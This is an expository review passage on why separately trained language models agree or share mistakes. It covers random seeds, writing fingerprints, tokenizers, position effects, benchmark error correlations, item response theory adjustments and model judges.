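Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared five training runs at each of five sizes of Pythia, a family of open language models. The models had between 14 and 410 million weights. The researchers measured how much two runs' predictions for the next token differed, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

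$$\text{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_s p(s) \log \frac{p(s)}{q(s)}$$

Here $p(s)$ and $q(s)$ are the probabilities that the two runs give to token $s$. The divergence is zero if the probabilities match exactly. If one run gives "Paris" 80% and "Lyon" 20%, and the other gives them 60% and 40%, the divergence is about 0.09.

The runs went through four phases:

| Training steps | Change in agreement | What the models were learning |
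|---|---|---|
| 0 to 16 | Almost none | Very little; all tokens remained about equally likely |
| 16 to 256 | Sharp rise | How common each token is, regardless of context |
| 256 to 2,000 | Sharp fall | How to use context, differently in each run |
| After 2,000 | Slow rise in larger models | How to use longer contexts |

Agreement between the models peaked early, around step 256, when they had learned little more than word frequencies. They then became less alike while their predictions improved, so models don't always agree more as they become more accurate.

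Larger models reconverged faster, while the smallest ended about as far apart as they had started. On rare tokens, the runs ended further apart than they began. They also differed more on nouns, verbs and adjectives than on words like "the" and "of". Training on identical text was therefore not enough to make these small models agree on the words that carry most of a sentence's factual content. *Convergent Learning* (2015) similarly found that image networks shared a core of features but also had rare ones that appeared in only one network.

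On some tasks, separately trained models agree almost completely. *Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic* (2026) reports that 50 transformers trained on a number theory problem made the same prediction 99.2% of the time, on average. Their disagreements looked like small, independent deviations from one shared function.

### Natural fingerprints

Models trained on the same data can also differ in how they write. In *Natural Fingerprints of Large Language Models*, Suzuki, Ri and Takase (2025) gave models the opening characters of web pages to continue, then trained a classifier to identify which model wrote each text. They call the traces that make identification possible "natural fingerprints".

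| Models compared | Accuracy | Chance | Share of the gap between chance and 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six public models, different data | 85.0% | 16.7% | 82% |
| Three sizes, same data | 55.6% | 33.3% | 33% |
| Three seeds, same data and size | 46.1% | 33.3% | 19% |

The public models also differed in design, so the first result can't be attributed to data alone. *Measuring Fingerprints of Web-filtered Text Datasets and Fingerprint Propagation Through Training* (2024) gives more direct evidence. In it, a classifier trained to recognise several web datasets could identify from a model's output which of them the model had learned from.

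For the models that differed only in seed, a classifier that just counted word pieces did nearly as well, at 44.5%, so the models differed mostly in how often they used particular words. That difference shrank as Suzuki and colleagues extended training from 10 billion to a trillion tokens. These results count against the claim that shared data immediately makes models identical, but they suggest that enough training on the same data brings models closer together. They provide little evidence about factual agreement, because two models can express the same mistake in different words.

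### Models of matter

Chemistry allows a stronger test, because models can learn about the same molecules from very different kinds of data. *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* (Edamadaka, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared 59 models. Some take a molecule as a string of characters, and others take it as the positions of its atoms in space. The 59 also included protein models and general-purpose language models.

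On small molecules, models that read each molecule as a text string had representations clearly related to those of models that use atomic positions. Language models given the strings matched the position-based models about as well as specialised string-based models did. Shared web text can't easily explain this, because the position-based models learned from physical simulations. The result supports the idea that models converge on the structure of the world, though the experiment could have counted against it. The strings and positions carried nearly the same information about these molecules, which is the condition under which Huh and colleagues' theory predicts a match.

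On familiar inorganic materials, models that predicted energies more accurately were more similar to the best model, Meta's UMA Medium, while weaker models differed from it and from one another. But similarity depended more on training data than on design. For example, an eSEN model was more like a model of another design trained on the same dataset than like an eSEN model trained on a different one. These results support both shared data and the structure of the world as explanations for why models agree.

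Good performance didn't always require the common representation. The MACE-OFF models predicted the energies of small molecules well, yet their representations were unlike those of other strong models. Edamadaka and colleagues think these models learned a solution that works only for a narrow range of molecules, and note that a model whose representation was closer to the common one did much better on a more varied test.

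The researchers then tested the models on structures unlike most of the training data, including large organic molecules. The models made worse predictions and shared fewer nearest neighbours than on familiar materials. But nearly all of them became more alike by measures that cover the whole representation. Their representations left out information needed to describe the molecules, and now grouped by the models' design instead of by their training data.

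These models agree because they have all failed to learn the same things, like the language models that had learned only word frequencies. Their overall similarity was highest where they performed worst, so treating it as a sign of accuracy would have been misleading.

Even on familiar structures, many of the models learned from energies calculated with density functional theory, an approximate method in quantum physics. If the approximation has systematic errors, the models could converge on them.

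### World models of one environment

A world model is a network that predicts how an environment will change after an action. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models*, trained such models in five simulated environments, including a maze and a rope. Each model had a fixed vision network, which turned pictures into vectors, and a trainable predictor. The predictors all had the same basic design, but the vision networks were of four kinds: three transformers (DINOv2, SigLIP and MAE) and a ResNet, an older design.

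The researchers compared the predictors within each environment by neighbour overlap. Learning to predict the environment seems to have produced some similarity that the predictors did not inherit from their vision networks, which were already somewhat alike. After one pass through the training data, the predictors were usually less alike than the vision networks. By the tenth pass their overlap had often risen again, especially among those using transformers, but the predictors had generally not become more like their own vision networks.

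The predictor using ResNet remained different. It was the worst planner in four environments, which might explain the difference there. But in the maze it succeeded in 76% of attempts, compared with 72 to 74% for the larger DINOv2 versions, whose representations were among the closest to the reference model's. Predictors can therefore plan about equally well in the same environment without sharing a representation.

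To test whether the similarity mattered in practice, the researchers used small trained connectors to join the first three layers of one predictor to the last three of another. A combination of DINOv2 and SigLIP succeeded 90% of the time in the maze and 62% in an environment with a wall. A combination with its first layers from the MAE model and its last from DINOv2 succeeded 74% of the time in the maze but only 2% with the wall. Some predictors had interchangeable parts, but this depended on the environment and on which model supplied the first layers.

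The experiment lacks an important control because it doesn't compare predictors trained in environments with different rules. If those predictors became as alike as the ones in the experiment, the cause would be their common design or training method, not the environment. The results are compatible with the predictors converging on the structure of the world, but they can't rule out that the similarity comes from the shared design or training.

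### Text about an altered world

For the second part of the ideal experiment, Krestnikov made altered copies of Wikipedia paragraphs by replacing names consistently. For example, France always became Japan, and Paris always became Tokyo. Krestnikov then trained models with 3.5 to 86 million weights on equal amounts of real and altered text. On new pairs of paragraphs, the models gave the real version the higher probability 45.9 to 48.7% of the time, so they showed no preference for it.

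This test is hard for any model because consistent renaming preserves most of the relations between things. If Tokyo is always the capital of Japan, little in the altered text looks wrong. The result refutes the idea that learning to predict text automatically favours truth, but Huh and colleagues' argument requires data that carry enough information about the world.

Krestnikov also varied how common a false rule was in mathematical training problems. When 60% of the solutions followed the rule, models preferred the false solution in 72% of test pairs. When 80% did, models preferred it in 90%. If two models each prefer the false solution in 90% of the same test pairs, they must both prefer it in at least 80% of them, even if their training runs were independent. The shared-data explanation predicts this agreement on error.

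Models can sometimes do better when the training text contains clues about which sources are reliable. In *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (2023), researchers trained models on equations from simulated authors, some more truthful than others. The models could separate true equations from false ones, and apply an author's truthfulness to unfamiliar operations, only if the data included a recognisable group of truthful authors. A model trained on real text might likewise reject a common error by giving more weight to sources that are usually right, but that won't help if those sources make the same error.

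### The effect of size

Most of these models are far smaller than the ones people use. The face networks had 7.6 million weights, the world-model predictors had about 19 million, and Krestnikov's largest language models had 3.08 billion. DeepSeek's R1, an open language model from early 2025, has about 685 billion weights, over 200 times as many as Krestnikov's largest.

Larger models may agree more, whether or not they are right. In experiments by Fehlauer and colleagues, larger models trained on the same text converged faster. In Krestnikov's experiments, increasing model size from 418 million to 3.08 billion weights did not correct a consistent error. When a single false rule competed with the correct solution, the correct solution received 50.2% of their combined probability in the smaller models and 49.3% in the larger ones.

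## Identical failures caused by tokenizers and transformer design

Separately trained models can fail in the same way for reasons unrelated to their training text. Almost all of them use a tokenizer to split text into tokens and a transformer to process them, so a limitation in either can affect models from every developer.

### From letters to tokens

Most developers build a tokenizer's list of tokens with byte-pair encoding. The procedure starts with single bytes, the units in which computers store text (an unaccented letter takes one). It finds the pair of neighbouring tokens that occurs most often in a large sample of text, adds the merged pair to the list, and repeats until the list reaches a chosen size. Llama 3's list has about 128,000 tokens and GPT-4o's about 200,000.

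Wegmann, Nguyen and Jurgens (2025), in *Tokenization is Sensitive to Language Variation*, built lists of several sizes, and the word "jumper" shows how the merging proceeds:

| Tokens in the list | Tokens in "jumper" |
|---|---|
| 500 | j, um, p, er |
| 4,000 | j, um, per |
| 32,000 | j, umper |
| 64,000 | jumper |

With the longest list, the model receives one number for the whole word. That number doesn't show that the word has six letters or that the last one is an r. A model can still learn spelling indirectly, for example from texts that spell words out, but *CUTE* (Edman, Schmid and Fraser, 2024) points out that the model has to infer the letters because it never receives them.

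### Miscounted letters

The best-known result of this is that chatbots used to count two r's in "strawberry", which has three. *State Stream Transformer (SST)* (2025) gives the usual tokens as "st", "raw" and "berry". It also quotes a model that wrote out all ten letters correctly and still answered two. The model had the separate letters by then, so the tokenizer can't be the whole explanation.

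The tokenizer also doesn't explain why the wrong answer was so often two. One possibility is that people who ask how to spell "strawberry" are usually unsure about the ending and are told "two r's". If so, the tokenizer made the question hard, and models learned the common wrong answer from their training text.

*CharBench* (Uzan and Pinter, 2025) tested seven models on words of 4 to 10 letters. On average, the models counted a given letter correctly 77% of the time but found the position of its last occurrence only 32% of the time. Counting accuracy had almost no correlation with the number of tokens in the word (−0.05 on average) and a stronger one with the number of times the letter actually appeared (−0.31). Longer tokens did make letters harder to locate. All seven models used byte-pair encoding, so these correlations show how much it matters exactly where a word is split, but not how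 much a model would gain from receiving individual letters.

Models that can't count letters may give different wrong counts. Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026), in *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, found that several small open models did little better than guessing. The Gemma and Qwen models nearly always gave one fixed answer, usually 1, while the Llama models spread their answers almost evenly. Gemma and Qwen would therefore agree on most words, and their shared answer would be correct whenever a letter occurred once, though neither had counted the letters.

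A common tokenizer design can thus make models fail on the same questions, which raises the correlation $\rho$ between their errors. Whether they also give the same wrong answer (measured by $c$) depends on what each model falls back on when it can't work out the answer.

By late 2025 the leading models answered the original strawberry question correctly, but *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026) reports that small variations, such as a misspelling with an extra r, still caused errors. In April 2026, ChatGPT's official account announced that the chatbot could now count the r's in "strawberry". TechRadar's *ChatGPT just announced it can finally pass* (2026) reports that when people tried "cranberry", which also has three r's, one user got an answer of one, and the article's writer, using GPT-5.5, got two. These answers suggest training on the famous example more than a general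 solution. Landymore's *ChatGPT Straight Up Tries to Gaslight User After Being Confronted* (2026) reports a similar mistake with the letter e in September. These cases show that such errors still occurred in 2026, but not how often, since people rarely share a correct count.

### Tasks that depend on single characters

Few people need a chatbot to count letters, but many practical tasks depend on individual characters. Hou, Hu and Zhang (2026), in *SubTokenTest*, collected ten of them, including aligning the columns of a table and reading a game board drawn in text. They kept the logic simple so that most of the difficulty would lie in tracking characters. Some of the results for two older models and two later models that reason at length before answering were:

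| Task | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | GPT-4 | GPT-5 (reasoning) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working out a text from a log of keystrokes | 0% | 94% | 0% | 100% |
| Masking digits in phone and card numbers | 54% | 96% | 59% | 98% |
| Checking diagonal lines on a Gomoku board | 30% | 81% | 34% | 94% |
| Encoding and decoding ciphers | 30% | 43% | 25% | 40% |

In the keystroke tasks, R1 used about 2,100 tokens per answer and V3 used about 21. Small models didn't benefit from reasoning in the same way. A 7-billion-parameter model trained to reason often did worse than a similar model without that training, because its long reasoning added mistakes.

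Hou and colleagues blame the tokenizer for these failures, but they didn't test a different one. DeepSeek built R1 from the same base model as V3, with the same tokenizer, and R1 still solved most of the tasks, partly by writing the text out one character at a time in its reasoning so that it could process each character separately. The tokenizer therefore makes these tasks hard for a model that answers immediately, but it doesn't make them impossible.

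### Changing only the tokenizer

In *TokSuite*, Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues (2026) trained 14 models that differed only in their tokenizers. All had about a billion weights and the same transformer design, mixture of text in five languages and number of training steps. If two tokenizers shared a token, its vector started with the same values in both models. The team used existing tokenizers, whose lists ranged from 259 to more than 256,000 tokens.

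The models unavoidably differed in how much text they were trained on, because each was given about 100 billion tokens and longer tokens contain more text. The model with a byte-level tokenizer was trained on about 100 gigabytes of text, and the one with Gemma 2's tokenizer on 471 gigabytes. The researchers also trained four models on equal amounts of text and found that the amount of text didn't explain the differences in robustness.

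They first chose easy multiple-choice questions, such as what the capital of France is, that most of the models answered correctly. Then they changed how the questions were written without changing what they meant, and measured the relative drop in accuracy. For example, a fall from 80% to 60% is a relative drop of 0.25.

| Change to the text | Average drop | Smallest drop (tokenizer) | Largest drop (tokenizer) |
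|---|---|---|---|
| Decorative letters, such as circled ones | 0.53 | 0.11 (XGLM) | 0.61 (Comma, mBERT) |
| Accents and vowel marks, in languages other than English | 0.44 | 0.33 (TokenMonster) | 0.55 (Llama 3.2) |
| Scientific diagrams and notation | 0.28 | 0.10 (TokenMonster) | 0.43 (Tekken) |
| Typing errors and other noise, in English | 0.15 | 0.10 (TokenMonster) | 0.19 (Aya) |

Decorative letters are the clearest case. Thirteen models lost more than half of their accuracy on them, while the one with XGLM's tokenizer lost about a tenth. That tokenizer first converts decorative characters into ordinary ones, so a circled "Paris" reaches the model as plain "Paris". But this also means the model can't write decorative letters or tell them from plain ones. Using smaller units didn't solve the problem. The byte-level model still dropped by 0.53, because a circled P consists of different bytes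 from a plain one.

Making the models bigger helped little. Versions with 300 million, 1 billion and 7 billion weights and the same tokenizer had average drops of 0.26, 0.26 and 0.22. These are large effects on accuracy for a single component, but the study doesn't report how often two models that missed a question chose the same wrong option.

### Miscounts that tokens don't explain

If splitting words into more tokens caused counting errors in general, lists whose items take more tokens should be harder to count. Ait Hou, Mankarious and colleagues (2026) tested this in *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon* by asking seven open models to count the items in lists of 3 to 15. Some lists contained common words like "apple" and "window", while others contained random strings of consonants and digits, which took about four times as many tokens per item.

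All seven models were more accurate on the random strings, by 7 to 24 percentage points. Qwen 2.5 32B, for example, went from 70% to 92%. This refutes the simple explanation that more tokens make counting harder. Other explanations based on the input remain possible, because random strings are also easier to tell apart, which may have helped. The result doesn't settle what happens with letters, because the model receives the items in a list as separate units, but not the letters inside a token.

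The wrong answers also differed between models. Qwen 32B always counted ten common words correctly, but with eleven words it was right only 5% of the time and usually answered twelve. Gemma 2 27B also tended to give even answers when the correct count was odd. Llama 3.1 70B nearly always undercounted, and OLMo 2 32B tended to answer with one of a few mid-range numbers. A reasoning model distilled into Qwen 32B showed almost the same gap between odd and even numbers as Qwen 32B, as expected if the pattern came from their common ancestor.

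When a model answered wrongly, a simple classifier could still recover the true count from its internal vectors 85 to 96% of the time. The models had apparently encoded the number but failed to output it. Asking three of them to list the items before answering raised their accuracy to between 97 and 100%.

Two models could make the same kind of mistake for different internal reasons. Ait Hou and colleagues found that reversing and halving the output of one late component corrected 20 to 25% of the errors on odd numbers in two Qwen models, but only 5.5% in Gemma 27B. So matching errors, like matching correct answers, don't show that two models share a mechanism.

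In a much larger study, *A Minimal Probe of Task Modeling in Language Models*, Dai and Fan (2026) gave 205 models, including leading ones from 2026, strings of identical items such as a row of a's. Every model whose limit they could determine lost count at some length. The median limit was 50 items and the highest was 627. But this shared weakness didn't make the models agree. The lengths at which a model failed, and its wrong answers there, were distinctive enough to identify it.

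The researchers used this to check a company that resold access to models under many names. The eight Claude names they scanned gave identical answers at 197 or more of 210 lengths, although the genuine models with those names have very different limits. The models sold as GPT and Grok matched one small OpenAI model. The reseller then confirmed that a single model was answering for each group. In this test, nearly identical errors meant that an apparent panel of models was one model, while different models failed differently.

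### Position and direction

Transformers have also shared weaknesses unrelated to spelling or counting. Nelson Liu and colleagues (2024) gave several models a question and a stack of documents, only one of which contained the answer. The models did best when that document came first or last and worse when it was in the middle. At its worst, GPT-3.5 Turbo answered less accurately than it had with no documents.

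Five models that read the same long report could agree on a false claim because they all overlooked a correction in the middle. Moving the correction to the beginning and asking again would show whether its position caused the error.

People show this effect too, remembering the beginning and end of a list best. State-space models, which read text in order and compress it into a summary of fixed size, tend to favour recent text. Adding one to a panel could help when the important passage is at the end, but probably not when it is in the middle.

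Models can also learn a fact in one direction only, a weakness Berglund and colleagues (2023) called the reversal curse. They found that GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but could name the celebrity when given the parent only 33% of the time. The training data contribute to this gap, because parents of celebrities appear in text mostly as answers to questions about their children. But the researchers also trained models on invented facts stated in one order, and those models couldn't answer questions in the reverse order.

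Nie and colleagues (2025) trained LLaDA, a diffusion language model that learns to fill in hidden words anywhere in a text instead of always predicting the next one. Given a line of a poem, LLaDA was about as good at supplying the line before as the line after, while GPT-4o was far better at the line after. LLaDA is also a transformer, so one-directional recall probably comes from left-to-right training rather than from the transformer design. A state-space model trained from left to right would be a poor test of this explanation because it would keep the suspected cause.

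Other failures persist when the design changes. Hou and colleagues note that models that read bytes instead of a fixed list of tokens still struggle with tasks that depend on characters. Some limits are mathematical. Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal (2024) proved, assuming a standard conjecture in complexity theory, that common state-space models can't track the positions of five objects through arbitrarily long series of swaps in a single pass, and transformers have the same limit. Writing down intermediate steps helps. In Dai and Fan's tests with four objects, reasoning let 12 of 13 models follow more swaps, typically more than four times as many.

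If a failure persists after a change of design, the original design can't be its only cause. The training data, the difficulty of the task or something else both designs share becomes a more likely explanation.

### Testing for a shared artifact

Researchers can use the same method to test whether a component causes models to agree on errors, by changing only that component and comparing the wrong answers again. Suppose two models with the same tokenizer give the same wrong answer on 60% of the questions they both miss. If otherwise identical models with different tokenizers do so on only 15%, the shared tokenizer caused most of that agreement. If the figure stays near 60%, something else caused it.

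Users can't retrain a commercial model, but they can change its input. *StringLLM* (2024) improved accuracy by putting spaces between the characters of a string, which splits it into smaller tokens. Uzan and Pinter object that such changes also make the input longer and less like the training text, so they don't isolate the tokenizer's effect. Even so, if several models give one count for "cranberry" and another for "c r a n b e r r y", their agreement on the first count shouldn't inspire much confidence.

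Errors like these are the clearest cases of models agreeing on a wrong answer, because anyone can check the answer and researchers can trace part of the cause to a known step in how the models process text. Although the correct answer is simple and fixed, that doesn't help models reach it if their input hides the information they need.

These findings are much less relevant to factual questions. A tokenizer can make a question harder to read, but it doesn't supply false claims about the world. All 14 models that Altıntaş and colleagues trained did well on the plain versions of the questions. When Wegmann and colleagues varied the tokenizer's vocabulary from 500 to 128,000 tokens, their models' average score on tasks that depend on meaning stayed between 75.6 and 76.6%. A different tokenizer would change how a model reads "vegetative electron microscopy", but the nonsense phrase would still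 be in its training text.

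## Shared mistakes on benchmarks

Models also make the same mistakes on ordinary exam questions, where tokenizers matter little. Researchers study this with benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions with an answer key. They focus on wrong answers because accurate models necessarily agree on most of the right ones. Two models that are each right 95% of the time must give the same answer to at least 90% of the questions.

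### Wrong answers on two leaderboards

Kim and colleagues analysed models' answers from two public leaderboards, which rank models by their scores on the same questions. The first, run by Hugging Face, had answers from 349 models to 12,032 questions, most with ten options. The second, Stanford's HELM, had answers from 71 models to 14,042 questions with four options. For each pair of models, the researchers took the questions that both missed and counted how often the two wrong answers matched.

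When two models on the Hugging Face leaderboard both answered a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 42% of the time on average, compared with 13% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. On HELM, they matched 60% of the time, compared with 33% at random. Every pair of models on Hugging Face and 97.5% of pairs on HELM matched more often than the random rate.

The researchers then used regression to estimate how wrong-answer agreement varies with each feature of a pair when the other measured features stay the same:

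| Feature of the pair | Hugging Face | HELM |
|---|---|---|
| Same company | +6.6 points | +2.2 points |
| Same base architecture | +7.6 points | no data |
| Both models one standard deviation more accurate than average | +5.0 points | +13.6 points |

Company and architecture explain only a small part of the agreement. On Hugging Face, two models of average accuracy with different companies and architectures still gave the same wrong answer about 40% of the time. On HELM, accuracy affected agreement much more than coming from the same company did.

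Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate how well 60 résumés fitted 30 job descriptions, and compared some of the ratings with their own. The errors of two models from different companies typically had a correlation of about 0.65. In a simulation, 20 firms each interviewed their top quarter of applicants. When each firm ranked applicants with a randomly chosen model, about 20% of applicants got no interviews, compared with 0.3% if the firms had picked applicants at random. Some of those applicants may have been poor candidates, so the 20% figure doesn't measure error alone.

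### An agreement score that adjusts for accuracy

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) introduced a measure called Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement (CAPA). It uses the probabilities models give to all the options, not only their final choices. Suppose one model gives option A 80% and option B 20%, while another gives them 60% and 40%. If each picked an answer according to its probabilities, they would pick the same one with probability $0.8 \times 0.6 + 0.2 \times 0.4 = 0.56$. The average of this probability over all questions is the observed agreement, $c_{\text{obs}}$.

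The expected agreement, $c_{\text{exp}}$, is what two unrelated models would reach if their errors were spread evenly over the wrong options. If $\bar p_1$ and $\bar p_2$ are the average probabilities that the models give to the correct answer, and each question has $n$ options, then

$$c_{\text{exp}} = \bar p_1\,\bar p_2 + \frac{(1-\bar p_1)(1-\bar p_2)}{n-1}$$

CAPA is the share of the possible extra agreement that the models actually show:

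$$\text{CAPA} = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

Suppose two models each answer 70 of 100 four-option questions correctly and always put all their probability on one option. If their answers were unrelated, they would agree on about 52 questions, 49 of them correctly. If they agree on 76, CAPA is $(0.76 - 0.52)/(1 - 0.52) = 0.5$.

That score could arise in very different ways. Both models might be right on 60 questions and give the same wrong answer on 16 of the 20 they both miss, which would suggest a shared bias. Or they might be right on the same 70 questions and match on only 6 of the 30 they both miss, which is less often than random guessing would produce. In the second case, the models miss the same questions but don't tend to give the same wrong answers.

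Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its group. On both benchmarks, CAPA was higher among more accurate models. The trend was stronger in models post-trained to follow instructions. The models were only slightly more similar on harder questions, so the researchers concluded that difficulty didn't explain the trend.

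### Models as judges and teachers

Shared mistakes distort results when one model grades another. Kim and colleagues tested this by using one model's answers as the answer key for the others. Suppose the judge is wrong on 20 of 100 questions, and a weaker model is right on 60, including 5 of those 20. The judge marks those 5 answers wrong. But if the weaker model gives the same wrong answer as the judge on 9 of the other 15, the judge marks those 9 correct, and the weaker model scores 64 instead of 60. A model that is better than the judge loses more points than it gains, because it is right on more of the questions that the judge misses. On both leaderboards, judges tended to overrate weaker models, especially those from their own company or family, and to underrate stronger ones.

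Goel and colleagues found a similar bias when judges read written answers and decided, without a key, whether each was correct. Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers from its much smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B and 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B, even though the Llama model had got 51% of the multiple-choice versions right and the smaller Qwen model 41%. All nine judges gave higher scores to models with which they had a higher CAPA. After the researchers controlled for accuracy, the correlation between similarity and score was still 0.35 to 0.65, depending on the judge. Using a judge from another company therefore doesn't guarantee impartiality.

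Similar mistakes also limit what one model can learn from another. Goel and colleagues trained larger models on labels produced by smaller ones, in 12 pairings on 15 tasks. On average, the larger models improved from 75.1% to 82.5% accuracy, above the smaller models' 79.2%. The larger models gained most on tasks where the two models had differed most at the start. The correlation between similarity and improvement was −0.85, or −0.35 after controlling for the difference in accuracy.

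Some of the improvement came from knowledge that only the smaller model had. Even after training on the true answers, the larger model missed some test questions that the smaller one got right. When it was trained on the smaller model's labels instead, the larger model got 42% of these questions right.

### Forecasts and numerical estimates

Models also share errors when they answer with a number. For *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probability of "yes" on 568 settled questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77. Removing 154 questions whose outcomes the models had probably seen in training left it almost unchanged, at 0.78. Spiro contrasts this with the 0.1 to 0.3 that earlier work reported for human forecasters.

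The correlation exaggerates how much the models have in common. Spiro defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Subtracting the same outcome from each forecast makes the models' errors correlated, as shared observations do for climate models. Suppose half the events happen, and two forecasters pick random numbers around 50%, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Their forecasts are unrelated to each other and to the events, but their errors have a correlation of $0.25/(0.25 + 0.04)$, or 0.86. A correlation of 0.77 is therefore weak evidence of a common source.

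The average direction of the errors is more informative. All three models overestimated the chance of "yes" by 7 to 14 percentage points. But even this shared bias could come from cautious forecasts near 50% if most of the events didn't happen.

A study of rough numerical estimates deals with this problem better. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, gave 15 open models 529 questions about quantities that can only be estimated. They measured errors in powers of ten, so an estimate of 1,000 for a true value of 100,000 has an error of −2. The models' average errors on each question correlated with one another at 0.83. A few extremely large or small quantities inflated that figure, and methods less sensitive to them gave 0.64 to 0.67.

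Here too, both models' errors depend on the true value. All 15 models overestimated small quantities and underestimated large ones, switching at about two million. When the researchers removed this trend, the correlation was still between 0.60 and 0.69. The models had no list of options, so a tempting wrong option can't explain the correlation. Models from the same family were not detectably more alike than others. Fortuna and Bertalanič couldn't identify the cause, which might be similar training text or something about the questions.

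### Newer models

More recent models still share mistakes. *The Future of Facts* (2026) reports that Gemini 3 Flash and GPT 5.4 agreed on false statements more often than expected by chance in all three of its datasets. In a small exploratory test with graduate-level science questions, *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) found that Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 shared wrong answers with OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models more often than expected by chance.

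Comparing models two at a time can underestimate the risk that they all fail at once. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) tested 67 models, including GPT-5.5, on 330 mathematics problems. All 67 missed the same 17 problems, or 5.2% of the set. Calculations based on how often pairs of models failed together predicted that all the models would miss only 2.1 to 2.6%. The true rate is uncertain with so few problems, but a harder set of mathematics problems gave a similar result.

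Differences in how models write can help to predict which ones will fail together. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, collected about 190,000 answers to open-ended prompts from 38 models, including GPT-5.6. They compared the answers with a file-compression program. If two texts have similar patterns, compressing them together saves space. For texts $x$ and $y$ with compressed sizes $C(x)$ and $C(y)$, and a size of $C(xy)$ when joined, the distance is

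$$\frac{C(xy) - \min\{C(x), C(y)\}}{\max\{C(x), C(y)\}}$$

If two texts compress to 1,000 bytes each and to 1,600 bytes together, their distance is 0.6. The researchers also scrambled the order of the bytes in each text and measured the distance again, so they could remove the part that came only from how often each character appeared.

Pairs of models with a greater remaining distance shared fewer mistakes on each of the ten benchmarks tested. The average correlation was −0.216 after controlling for accuracy and similarity of meaning. The relationship is modest and depends on the scrambling step, since the unadjusted distance correlated slightly in the opposite direction. Still, the prompts were separate from the benchmark questions, so the models' ordinary writing contained some information about their shared mistakes.

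Tieman and Markou corrected for tempting wrong answers by checking how often the other 36 models chose the same wrong answer on each question. Even the fifth of model pairs that differed most shared more mistakes than this baseline predicted. But they calculated the baseline as if two models' failures were unrelated, so questions that are hard for every model could account for some of the excess.

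### Hard questions and tempting options

Shared mistakes can come from a tempting wrong answer rather than a shared artifact. Suppose an exam asks for the original price of a shirt that costs \$80 after a 20% discount. The answer is \$100, but many people add 20% to \$80 and get \$96. A good test writer will include \$96 as an option. Two models with no training text in common could both choose it for the same reason people do. A tempting option makes the models' wrong answers match, which difficulty alone does not.

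Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their measure ignores such differences between questions. To account for them, researchers can use item response theory, a method that psychologists developed for human exams. In the version used by Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, the probability that model $j$ answers question $i$ correctly is

$$\Phi(a_i\theta_j + d_i)$$

Here $\theta_j$ is the model's ability, $d_i$ is how easy the question is, and $a_i$ is how strongly success on it depends on ability. The function $\Phi$ turns the total into a probability, so a total of 1 gives 84% and −1 gives 16%.

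The researchers estimate these values from all the models' results, then subtract the predicted probability of a right answer from each result, which is 1 for right and 0 for wrong. A model that misses a question it had an 84% chance of getting right has a remainder of −0.84. If its chance was only 16%, the remainder is −0.16. Correlating two models' remainders therefore gives joint failures on easy questions much more weight than joint failures on hard ones.

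This adjustment can remove most of the apparent similarity. In *When Do Diverse Models Fail Together?*, Zinner (2026) analysed results from 395 models on 27,842 questions. The median CAPA between models was 0.498, but the median correlation of their remainders was −0.018. The adjustment may not be responsible for the entire drop, because CAPA depends on which wrong option the models choose, whereas the second figure appears to depend only on whether they were right. Zinner's report comes from a technology website, and the data published with it aren't enough to repeat the whole analysis. In a second test, with ten models and 1,500 new questions, a small positive dependence between model families (0.068) remained after the adjustment.

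Academic work by Jo and colleagues supports the main finding, though one of them, Nikhil Garg, also co-wrote the study by Kim and colleagues. Jo's team analysed the same two leaderboards using the same statistic, with and without adjusting for question difficulty. They also treated every answer option as a separate item, so their adjustment covered tempting wrong answers as well as hard questions. Adjusting for difficulty greatly reduced the correlations, and some went from strongly positive to slightly negative.

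However, the adjustment can also hide real shared error, because it estimates difficulty from the models' own failures. If every model in a panel describes the invented eye condition bixonimania as real, the adjustment rates a question about it as extremely hard and attributes all of their agreement to that difficulty. Jo and colleagues showed this problem with 40 random forests, statistical models built from decision trees, which predicted whether people earned over \$50,000 a year. The forests' errors seemed unrelated when analysed alone, and the shared errors appeared only when the researchers added other kinds of models, including 25 artificial ones that were right or wrong at random. Similarly, OpenAI's models on HELM looked independent until the researchers compared them with models from other companies.

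Jo and colleagues also proved that a sufficiently flexible account of difficulty can explain any pattern of agreement without shared error, so the statistics alone can't show whether models share errors. On Hugging Face, the models formed two clusters that matched their origins better than their strengths in particular subjects, which suggests that some of their errors come from how they were made. On HELM, the researchers couldn't tell whether the models were nearly independent or so alike that the adjustment hid their shared errors.

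A shared mistake is equally misleading to someone deciding whether to trust an answer, whatever caused it, but the remedy depends on the cause. If the error comes from text the models have in common, a model trained on different text could help. If the question invites the mistake, that model may do no better. Researchers could estimate a question's difficulty from people's exam results instead of the models' own, but this would only partly solve the problem, because people wrote most of the training text and may have passed on their own mistakes.

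### Errors in the answer key

Sometimes the models are right and the answer key is wrong. Humanity's Last Exam is a benchmark of very difficult questions written by experts. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) closely reviewed 99 of its physics questions and found 16 whose official answers were incorrect or physically impossible. *HLE-Verified* (2026), a revised version of the exam, cites an estimate by the research organisation FutureHouse that about 30% of the chemistry and biology answers are probably wrong.

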